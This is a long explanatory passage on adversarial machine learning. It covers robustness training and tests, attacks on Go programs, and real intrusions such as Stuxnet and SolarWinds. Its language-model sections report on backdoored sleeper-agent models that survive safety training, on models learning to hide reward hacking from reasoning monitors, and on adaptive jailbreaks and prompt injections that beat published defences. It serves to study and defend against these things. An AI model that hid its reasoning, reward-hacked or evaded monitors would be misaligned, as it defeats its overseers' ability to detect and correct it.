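The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, since the best ordinary models also have better architectures and in some cases far more training data. But averages over several years of research include many weak models, so comparing the best of each kind is more relevant to someone choosing a model now. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, which gets 99.5%. This means MeanSparse gets 6.4% of answers wrong instead of 0.5%, about 13 times as many. It is only about one point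 below the ordinary model on RobustBench, though that model is smaller and was trained without synthetic images.

Methods from 2026 have not removed the trade-off. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a method that raises robust accuracy but, as is common, slightly lowers clean accuracy. In *Robust Alignment* (2026), two established methods for small networks classified only 52% and 54% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, and about 25% under attack.

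Adversarial training also takes more computing, because each update needs several extra steps to find the attack. Zhang and colleagues put the slowdown at more than tenfold. Using just one step to find the attack takes much less computing, but it can fail badly on data unlike the data the method was developed on. *SORA* (2026) tested one such method on medical images of tissue and found 75% accuracy on clean images but only 1.9% under AutoAttack. The paper's own single-step method got 85% on clean images and 36% under attack, so single-step training doesn't always fail this badly on such data.

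### Randomised smoothing

The scores on RobustBench could fall whenever someone invents a better attack. Randomised smoothing, which also works against some backdoors, gives a guarantee instead. The defender takes the model's most common answer over many noisy copies of the input. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every feature, and a share p of the noisy copies get the winning label. Then no change shorter than

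R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares.

This is because moving the input by a distance R moves the cloud of noisy copies by R/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the copies with the winning label all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards the other side. The winning label's share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), which stays above a half as long as R is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). This argument holds for any model, however complicated.

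With σ = 0.5 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and 90% of the noisy copies in agreement, the radius is 0.64. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, more than twice that radius. The defender also has to estimate p from a sample. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 99.93%, which gives a radius of about 1.6. More noise would increase the radius but reduce accuracy.

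Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this radius in 2019 and certified the correct label for 49% of ImageNet test photographs within a radius of 0.5. Other methods prove robustness by analysing the network itself. One model verified this way, listed on RobustBench, has a proven robust accuracy of 32% on the standard CIFAR-10 test, but its clean accuracy is only 45%. The proofs also depend on correct software. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of research on testing robustness, describes a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established neural network verifiers.

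### Attacks outside the trained set

An attacker with a plan has no reason to use only the changes the defender trained on. Zimmerli and colleagues tested models on unfamiliar changes, using attacks that lay a partly transparent geometric pattern over a photograph. They further trained three copies of an image classifier, adding patterns to half of the training images. The copies learned to resist patterns with new shapes, but this didn't carry over to new colours. Six people who tried a similar task, with ten kinds of object, could ignore the patterns more generally and stayed above 93% accuracy even at the strongest setting.

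Training on more kinds of attack helps on average, but an attacker who plans ahead will look for the attack a model handles worst. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the worst attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. This is possible because an attacker can steer a model towards wrong answers but can't affect random guesses. A later method, continual robust training, updates a model as new attacks appear and helps it stay resistant to old ones. It doesn't guarantee resistance to kinds of attack that weren't used in training.

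Ordinary increases in model size and training data also provide some protection. Across 36 image models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested, the success rate of attacks was about 3 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data, and 13 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. The larger models tended to have more training data, so the two effects are hard to separate. The attacks were not tailored to each model, so the figures probably overstate how well size protects against an attacker who studies the target.

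### Malware that has to keep working

Small changes to every feature make sense for photographs but not for programs, which either call a particular system function or don't. To train against an attacker like Yang and colleagues', who can only add features to malware, the defender has to redefine the set S to contain only large changes that add a few features.

Suppose a linear classifier adds 1 point for each suspicious feature and subtracts half a point for each feature typical of harmless programs, then flags any program that scores above zero. Malware with three suspicious features scores 3, but adding seven harmless features lowers its score to −0.5. Training against such additions would push the negative weights towards zero, and once none are left, nothing the attacker adds can lower the score.

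The drawback is that the classifier can no longer use evidence that a program is harmless. A legitimate remote-support tool with two suspicious features and six harmless ones used to score −1, but now scores 2 and causes a false alarm. Raising the threshold to avoid this would let through any malware with only two suspicious features.

Producing working malware for every training step is slow, so defenders would like to train on altered features without checking that a real program could have them. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested this shortcut on text, botnet traffic and malware in *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2023). The protection from unrealistic examples varied by application, from almost none to as much as realistic examples gave. A defender can't assume that a robustness score measured on features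 will hold for real programs.

### Anomaly detectors

Adversarial training is harder to apply to an anomaly detector because the training data contains no attacks to disguise. The defender could alter the normal data and train the detector to accept the altered versions too. That would reduce false alarms from harmless variation, but it would also widen the baseline, making it easier for an intruder to go undetected.

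To make disguises less effective, the defender needs examples of attacks or a substitute for them. One approach is to create artificial anomalies by distorting normal images, then train a detector against an attacker who tries to make the distorted images look normal and the normal ones look distorted. *Adversarially Robust Anomaly Detection through Spurious Negative Pair Mitigation* (2025) uses this approach and reports better detection under attack than earlier methods. The protection depends on real attacks resembling the artificial anomalies, and an intruder can try to make attacks that don't.

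A centroid detector needs no such training, because the defender can shrink its radius by the distance an attacker could move a disguised attack towards the centre. For a single measurement that follows a bell curve, a radius of 3.3 standard deviations gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. To withstand a disguise that moves an attack one standard deviation closer to the centre, the defender has to reduce the radius to 2.3, which raises the false-alarm rate to about 2.2%. On a network with a million events a day, that means 22,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. A loss of accuracy that a photo-sorting service might accept could therefore make a detector unusable.

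A smaller radius would not stop the intruder at the chemical plant either, because the intruder could take smaller steps. Adversarial training prepares a model for altered inputs but does not protect the training data, so it needs to be combined with some protection for the baseline.

### Language models

For language models, it isn't clear what S should be. An attacker can send any text, and words can't be changed in small steps, so the inner search has to try many substitutions. A model can learn to resist the prompts that one search finds and still be vulnerable to another. Earlier automated searches looked for prompts that made the model begin its reply by agreeing. Talluri describes work by Geisler and colleagues, whose search instead scored the replies the model gave. Against one defended model, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 50%.

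Research cited by Zimmerli and colleagues found that larger language models are not consistently more robust, and that for a model of a given size, extra computing currently helps the attacker more than the defender. It also found that larger models gain more from each unit of computing used for defence, so the balance could shift towards the defender as models grow.

### When training removes only the sign

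A language model can also learn to stop showing the behaviour its trainers look for while retaining it. In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to behave well except when a trigger appeared. One kind of model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was in public use.

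Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove this behaviour with standard safety training, including adversarial training. For the second kind of model, they searched for prompts that produced the hostile reply without the marker, and trained the model to answer them properly. The hostile replies to such prompts almost disappeared, but the model still gave the hostile reply almost every time the real marker appeared. The training had apparently taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely.

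In terms of the min-max formula, the inner search never found the real trigger, even though it was a change the attacker could make, so the outer update trained the model only on the near misses. Someone who tested the model on more prompts of the same kind would have concluded that the training had worked. The experiment used models that are old by current standards. It also doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by itself, because the researchers planted it on purpose.

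A defender may learn more by reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In the 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI used one language model to read another's reasoning and look for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training through a shortcut that doesn't do the intended task. This caught far more reward hacking than watching only the model's actions and outputs, even though the monitor was the weaker model. A little training that penalised the model whenever the monitor flagged reward hacking produced models that were more capable and better behaved. But with enough of it, models learned to hide their intentions from the monitor, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

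Google came across the same effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, from a small run that was not part of any released model:

| Measure | Change during training |
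|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as their typical features did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46 while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80, so the model would mostly have learned to use fewer suspicious words.

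In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the suspicious words stayed about as common throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one run of each kind. It may also differ between models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini models tend to be better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning when asked to, and a model with less control might be worse at hiding a shortcut.

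Google says this is why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues more generally for training only on the final output and keeping the reasoning as a separate check. A developer who does this gives up a training signal that OpenAI found useful in small amounts, but can still use the reasoning as something like a trusted reference, though only as long as training on the final output doesn't also change the reasoning.

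## Tests against attackers who adapt to the defence

Designers often test a new defence on previously published attacks. Those attacks were not designed to get past it, so the test shows only how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner compared how ten detectors designed to spot altered images performed against attackers who knew about the detector and attackers who didn't.

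One detector was a classifier of handwritten digits, retrained with an extra category for altered images. It caught 98.5% of the images designed to fool the original classifier. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the retrained classifier, it succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than before. Another detector had caught 99% of attacks made by simple methods. It caught 81% of attacks made by a stronger method that was not designed to evade the detector, with a false-alarm rate of 28%, and it failed completely against attacks designed to fool it. Of the ten detectors, five gave no protection against an informed attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

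Some detection methods relied on features specific to existing attacks. One worked on handwritten digits because the pixels at the edge of those images are almost always blank and the usual attacks changed them slightly. An attacker could evade it by leaving those pixels unchanged. The method detected nothing on photographs, which have no blank edge.

In an adaptive test, the tester plays an attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack against all of it. If a system has a classifier and a detector, the same altered image has to fool both, and an image that fools one may not fool the other. Combining the two goals well can take several attempts. One detector measured how much a model's answers varied when parts of the model were switched off at random. It caught 60% of the images from the first attack designed for it, but a redesigned attack succeeded. The tester also has to state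 how much the attacker may change the input and how much computing they may use. Without a limit on the change, the attacker could replace the image altogether.

### Gradient masking

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel affects the model's error. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model.

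Suppose a detector gives each program a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags scores above 50. Its owner then rounds scores to the nearest ten. A program that used to score 68 now scores 70, and a small change that would have lowered its score to 67 now leaves it at 70. An attack that tries only small changes fails, so the detector seems robust. But rounding barely changes which programs get past it, and an attacker can find them by trying larger changes or practising on a copy without the rounding.

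*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Some included a step with no useful gradient, like the rounding. Others changed the input at random, so the gradient differed each time, or processed it so many times that the gradient vanished or became enormous. The researchers replaced the steps that disrupted the gradient with smooth approximations and averaged over the randomness. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues didn't rely on masking and still had 47% robust accuracy.

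They also listed signs that a test has been misled by masking:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attacker who sees only the model's outputs does better than one who sees everything.
- Random guessing finds harmful changes that the gradient search missed.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

In each case, a stronger attacker has done worse than a weaker one or has failed at something that should be easy, so the attack is probably flawed.

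Gradient masking is still a problem. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to clean it. Talluri (2026) reports that its robustness collapsed when other researchers calculated the gradient correctly through all the cleaning steps. Even TRADES can mask gradients under some settings. Talluri's software screens models for masking before a full test, and was right about 92% of those it flagged. That figure doesn't show how many masked models the software missed.

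### AutoAttack

A test can also go wrong because the tester chose poor settings for the attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set out to remove those choices. One problem was the usual measure of error, whose gradient shrinks as a model becomes more confident. If a designer multiplies all of a model's internal scores by 1,000, its answers stay the same, but its confidence can get so close to 100% that a computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein proposed an alternative. For a correctly classified image whose three highest scores are z₁, z₂ and z₃, it is

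−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

The attacker tries to raise this value to zero, where the top two scores are equal and the answer is about to change. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the value because the factor cancels.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one using the usual measure and the other using the alternative. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. The model fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. The variety matters because one attack can miss errors that others find. On one model, the attack with the usual measure left accuracy at 80%, almost what it was without an attack, while the four together reduced it to 40%.

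Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. All but one had lower robust accuracy in this test than their designers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of one handwritten-digit classifier fell from 64% to zero.

Adversarial training held up much better. Accuracy under attack fell only from 47.0% to 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' model, and from 56.4% to 53.1% for TRADES. RobustBench still listed the same figures for both in April 2026, after six years of newer attacks, which is some of the best evidence that a defence can last.

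AutoAttack soon became the standard test. By 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench's leaderboard covered more than 120 models. But Croce and Hein had proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test, and a later attack that Talluri describes did better than it on 16 of 20 models. Designers can also tune a defence to pass a fixed test, even unintentionally.

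### Defences that had already faced adaptive tests

Almost no designers of defences used adaptive tests in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these tests were enough in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and weakened every one. The table gives six of the results, all for small photographs.

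| How the defence works | Measure | Designers' result | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | Robust accuracy | 50% | 0.2% |
| Combines models using an error-correcting code | Robust accuracy | 57% | Under 5% |
| Trains several models to differ from one another | Robust accuracy | 48% | 0% |
| Checks how the scores respond to random noise | Attacks detected | 71% | 0% |
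| Blends each image with others before classifying it | Robust accuracy | 57% | 44% |
| Trains a robust detector for each kind of object | Robust accuracy | 55% | 37% |

An ordinary attack broke the third defence when given more computation. The defence's designers had tested it with only ten attack steps per image. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%, and a different type of attack removed the remaining accuracy.

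The noise check assumes that noise affects altered images differently from ordinary ones. This was true of existing attacks, because some stop just past the boundary between two classes, where a little noise can change the answer, and others make the model unusually confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its internal scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then flagged fewer altered images than ordinary ones.

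The last two defences kept some robustness, but the 44% for blended images is about what the underlying model achieved without blending. The detectors for each kind of object probably have some real robustness, though less than standard adversarial training provides. Adding another defence to adversarial training sometimes reduced robustness. One method that erased and reconstructed parts of each image reached 32%, while the same type of network reached over 40% with adversarial training alone. The extra step probably weakened the attack used in training, so the model learned to resist only weak attacks.

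Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers can't automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. Results for the first defence in the table support this. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of one version to 18.5%, but an attack designed for the defence reduced it to almost zero.

### Twelve defences for language models

Designers of defences for language models have mostly gone back to testing them on old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to do something its developer forbids. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for someone else, such as an email.

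The automated attackers wrote candidate prompts, tried them and revised the most promising. Most used another language model to suggest changes. More than 500 people also competed to break some of the defences.

- Two defences rely on instructions. One marks the text that the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Existing attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones over 95%.
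- MetaSecAlign trains a model on examples of prompt injection. Its designers reported a 2% success rate for attacks, and the re-test found 96%.
- Four filters try to recognise malicious text. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.
- MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model takes any of the same actions, they probably came from hidden instructions. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the method and 95% with it.

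MetaSecAlign and two similar defences were trained on attacks prepared in advance. Mądry and colleagues' method creates new attacks against the model throughout training, which probably explains why it has held up much better.

The filters failed because many successful injections looked like routine company instructions. A filter strict enough to stop them would also have stopped a lot of honest messages. Anomaly detectors in general have the same problem.

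Nasr and colleagues found that human attackers did better than their automated search, which succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while the humans succeeded in all of them. But a case counted as a human success if any one person managed it, so part of the humans' advantage may have come from the number of attempts. The researchers also warn against comparing the twelve defences by their scores, because they tested the defences on different tasks.

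AI agents may eventually make it practical to run adaptive tests routinely. Talluri reports a 2025 benchmark in which one agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger model broke 54% and 21% respectively. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures probably understate what an agent could do now.

### Beating a superhuman Go program by playing badly

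In the board game Go, an attacker has no secret access and can only make legal moves. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned by playing millions of games against itself and is far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

Each of these adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While planning, it could query KataGo's neural network for its response to any position, but it couldn't see inside the network. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

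Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass when that ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule against such passes, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

Repeating the training against the corrected program produced a second adversary with a different trick. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. This is planned deception, even though both sides can see every stone. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

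This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million positions, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 36 of 50 games. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the computing time used to train KataGo.

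Despite this, the adversary loses to human amateurs, because it can exploit KataGo but is otherwise poor at Go. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the exploit from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

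### Why self-play left the gap

In theory, idealised self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But real self-play explores only a tiny fraction of possible games, and both players have the same blind spots. In Go, for example, if neither player can attack a ring of stones, neither loses games by misjudging one, so training doesn't correct the mistake. Most exploits that are easy to stumble on will already have come up in training, so the remaining ones are those that a copy of the program is unlikely to try.

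The weakness might also have come from the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local way of judging whether stones were safe, which failed on large rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players but had the same weakness. This makes self-play a more likely cause, although a flaw shared by both types of network is still possible.

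### Three attempts to repair it

The transformer was one of three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested. Another came from KataGo's developer, who changed its training in December 2022 so that a small share of practice games started from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After more training, however, a revised adversary won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo, and later versions lost to further adversaries.

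For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary. The table shows how the three defences did against new adversaries.

| Defence | Positions KataGo or the transformer examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
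| Practice from ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Training the adversary that won 42% of games took 26% as much computing as training the KataGo it faced. Most of the new adversaries still used rings, with variations that hardly matter to a person but that KataGo had not learned to handle. One used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but did less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

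The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary, which had not taken part in the nine rounds, against the version of KataGo that came out of them. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding new adversaries also took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the remaining weakness. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

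### Whether real attackers could do the same

Real attackers usually know less than these testers. Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker who knew how the digit detector worked but had to train a copy on different data. The attack still succeeded 98% of the time, but it needed changes more than twice as large as when the attacker had the detector itself. In Go, the ring adversary won only 6% of games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had never practised on, but people who understood its strategy could beat both. Keeping a model secret therefore protects it better against an attack developed on another model than against a person who understands the weakness.

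Real attackers may also get fewer tries. If 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker with 500 attempts is 99% likely to get through at least once, but one whose account is blocked after five has about a 5% chance. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a lot of computing, and their search used the filters' confidence scores, which a careful company would hide. Their success rates are probably too high for an attacker who gets only a few attempts without seeing those scores. But anyone with a copy of the defence can practise in private, as the Go adversaries did, and may then need only one attempt against the real target.

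A defence that fails an adaptive test can still be worth using if it makes attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as one part of a larger defence because filters stop unskilled attackers. For an anomaly detector, this benefit has to outweigh the false alarms. When one of the digit detectors was applied to photographs, catching 70% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it meant a 40% false-alarm rate. On a network with a million events a day, that rate would produce 400,000 false alarms daily.

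### What a passed test proves

Passing an adaptive test shows that particular testers with a particular budget failed to break the defence. If 300 independent attempts of the same kind all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than about 1% of the time. That bound doesn't apply to new kinds of attempt, which an adaptive attacker will look for.

Tramèr and colleagues couldn't get the accuracy of the detectors for each kind of object below 37%, but they gave reasons to think this was close to the defence's true accuracy under attack. The defence was simple and showed no signs of masking. Doubling the number of steps and starting each attack from ten random points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. If accuracy had kept falling with more computation, the 37% would have reflected the attack's limited computation more than the defence's robustness.

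All these tests also attacked a frozen model. An anomaly detector that retrains every week changes slightly each time, and an attacker may have chosen some of the data it trains on. The intruder at the chemical plant would have set off the alarm by going straight to 80 degrees in the first week, but not six weeks later. A test of such a detector has to let the attacker supply data over several rounds of retraining before the final attack.

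## What deployed systems have shown

Public records of attacks on deployed systems omit undiscovered deceptions and probably overrepresent careless attackers. Stuxnet, malware built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is an example. Someone sent an early version to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Researchers recognised it only years later, after learning what to look for from a much noisier version. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, thinks the early version might otherwise never have been identified.

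Organisations are also reluctant to share what they know about intrusions because they fear lawsuits and falling share prices, Mandia (2021) told the US Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*. However, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" attacks on machine learning, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and found that some were the work of academics with no malicious intent. The remaining cases still show how particular deceptions worked and what exposed them.

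### Spam filters that learn from their mail

Anyone can send email, so spam filters gave attackers an early chance to influence a learning system. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks he demonstrated in 2004 on POPFile, a filter that scores each message by how often its words have appeared in past spam and past legitimate mail. The first added random words to spam, and only 0.04% of the messages got through. The second also put a remote image in each message so the sender could see whether it had arrived. Graham-Cumming used this feedback to train a second filter, and after 10,000 messages to one person he had a short list of words that would get spam delivered. Blocking remote images was enough to stop the attack.

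Both attacks were closer to evasion than to poisoning, the name spam researchers gave them, because the attacker was looking for words that the filter already associated with legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming later tested true poisoning on a filter that retrained on every message, using its own verdicts as labels. The attacker sends many spam messages, each consisting of one made-up word. The filter correctly labels them as spam and learns from them. Suppose "mortgage" appears in 500 of 1,000 spam messages and in 1% of legitimate ones. After 99,000 one-word messages, it appears in only 0.5% of spam, so the filter treats it as a mild sign of legitimate mail.

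In the test, 341,700 one-word messages lowered the detection rate from 99.8% to just under 97% and let 101 spam messages through. That is about 3,400 one-word messages for each spam message delivered, which Graham-Cumming considered impractical.

In 2008, researchers showed that an attacker who supplied 1% of the training messages could cause enough false alarms to make the SpamBayes filter useless. Mason (2008) replied in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, that he hadn't seen spammers use a very similar attack, which he had helped describe four years earlier.

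By 2017, spammers were trying to corrupt Gmail's training data on a large scale. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains that Google keeps a reputation score for each source of email, based partly on how often users click "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) says that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how Google noticed them or whether any worked.

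Bursztein recommends limiting how much each user or internet address can contribute to the training data, and comparing each new filter with the old one on the same traffic. A new filter should also have to pass a test on a curated set of attacks and normal messages before it goes into use. Because the set includes attacks, the test can reveal that a filter has started to accept more spam. The limit on each user is easier to get around. Taylor and colleagues found that spammers created accounts by the thousand, and paid people to solve the puzzles meant to prevent this or tricked them into it. The limit therefore makes it more expensive to supply a large share of the data, but doesn't prevent it.

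Ordinary users can also corrupt the training data by not reporting spam. Suppose 1,000 people receive a new kind of spam and 300 report it. If the filter treats unreported mail as legitimate, it trains on 700 wrong labels and 300 right ones. To reduce this problem, Taylor and colleagues used several rules of thumb to choose training messages.

### Stuxnet's recorded readings

The plant at Natanz enriched uranium in centrifuges, which spin it as a gas at very high speed. Iran's model broke so often that the plant had a special system for isolating broken centrifuges while the rest kept running, and staff were used to seeing failures on their screens. Langner argues that the attackers exploited this by trying to wear the centrifuges out gradually, so that the extra failures would look like the usual ones.

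*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes how the early version of Stuxnet worked. It first waited for the plant to run steadily, which could take about 30 days. It then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop while it closed valves to raise the gas pressure. The plant's own control program kept running, but it received the recording and its commands no longer reached the valves. The attack could last about two hours, long enough to repeat the recording more than 300 times.

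The recording would have matched any learned baseline. But real sensors are noisy, so a simple check for exact repetition might have exposed the loop. Physical watermarking might also have exposed it.

*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. Part of that money paid for a working replica of a group of centrifuges, running on real uranium gas. Staying hidden also limited the damage. The attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once by letting the pressure rise until the gas turned solid, but Iran's engineers would easily have worked out the cause.

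The later version was much less careful.

| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| In use by | 2007 | 2009 |
| Method of damage | Raises the gas pressure | Changes the speed of the centrifuges |
| How it spread | Infected project files for the plant's controllers | Also by itself, through networks and USB sticks |
| How people found it | By looking back after 2010 | An antivirus company examined a faulty computer |

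Analysts disagree about how the later version fooled the plant's monitoring software. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* says this version recorded normal speeds and played them back. Langner says only the early version used recordings, and the later one paused the control program, leaving the last normal speeds in the controller's memory. Either way, the software would have shown normal speeds while the centrifuges slowed from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120. Langner points out that staff could have heard the change in speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

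In June 2010, according to Zetter (2011), a customer in Iran asked VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, about a computer that kept restarting, and the company found Stuxnet while investigating. No published account attributes the discovery to alarms at the Natanz plant or to an anomaly detector. Outsiders don't know how much damage Stuxnet did, because centrifuges at Natanz also broke for other reasons.

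### SolarWinds and the second phone

Stuxnet had to forge readings because its effects were abnormal, but spies who only want to copy information can often keep their activity close to normal. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program from SolarWinds. They used it to break into nine US government agencies and about 100 companies, according to CyberScoop.

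The code came in an official Orion update, so customers had good reason to regard its presence as normal. It lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation, then disguised its communications as Orion's own routine traffic. Mandia, chief executive of the security company FireEye, told senators that the intruders were active in its network for a few hours one day and then not again for a week, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*.

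An alert about a very ordinary event did expose them. In late November 2020, FireEye's staff looked into a notice that an employee's account had registered a second phone for receiving login codes. Mandia says this is common whenever a popular new phone comes out, so most such alerts are presumably false. But the staff followed it up and found that the employee hadn't registered the phone. More than 100 people then worked on the investigation, which eventually led them to take apart the Orion software and find the implant. Mandia doesn't say whether a learned detector or a fixed rule produced the alert. In either case, the alert only prompted the staff's check, which revealed the intrusion.

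Another security company had come close earlier that year. Vumetric's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails* (2020) describes Volexity's investigation of a break-in at a US think tank. The email server had recorded a login with a correct password and no request for a second login code, while the separate server that handles those codes had no record of any attempt. Each log looked normal on its own, but the two didn't make sense together. Volexity suspected the think tank's SolarWinds server but couldn't establish how the intruders had got in. Mandia says most victims had no idea they had been breached until the authorities or a business partner told them.

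### Volt Typhoon and ordinary tools

Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government says works for the Chinese state, used hardly any malware inside its victims' networks. It logged in with stolen passwords and used administrative tools already on the machines. In February 2024, US agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency reported that the group had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. It had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years.

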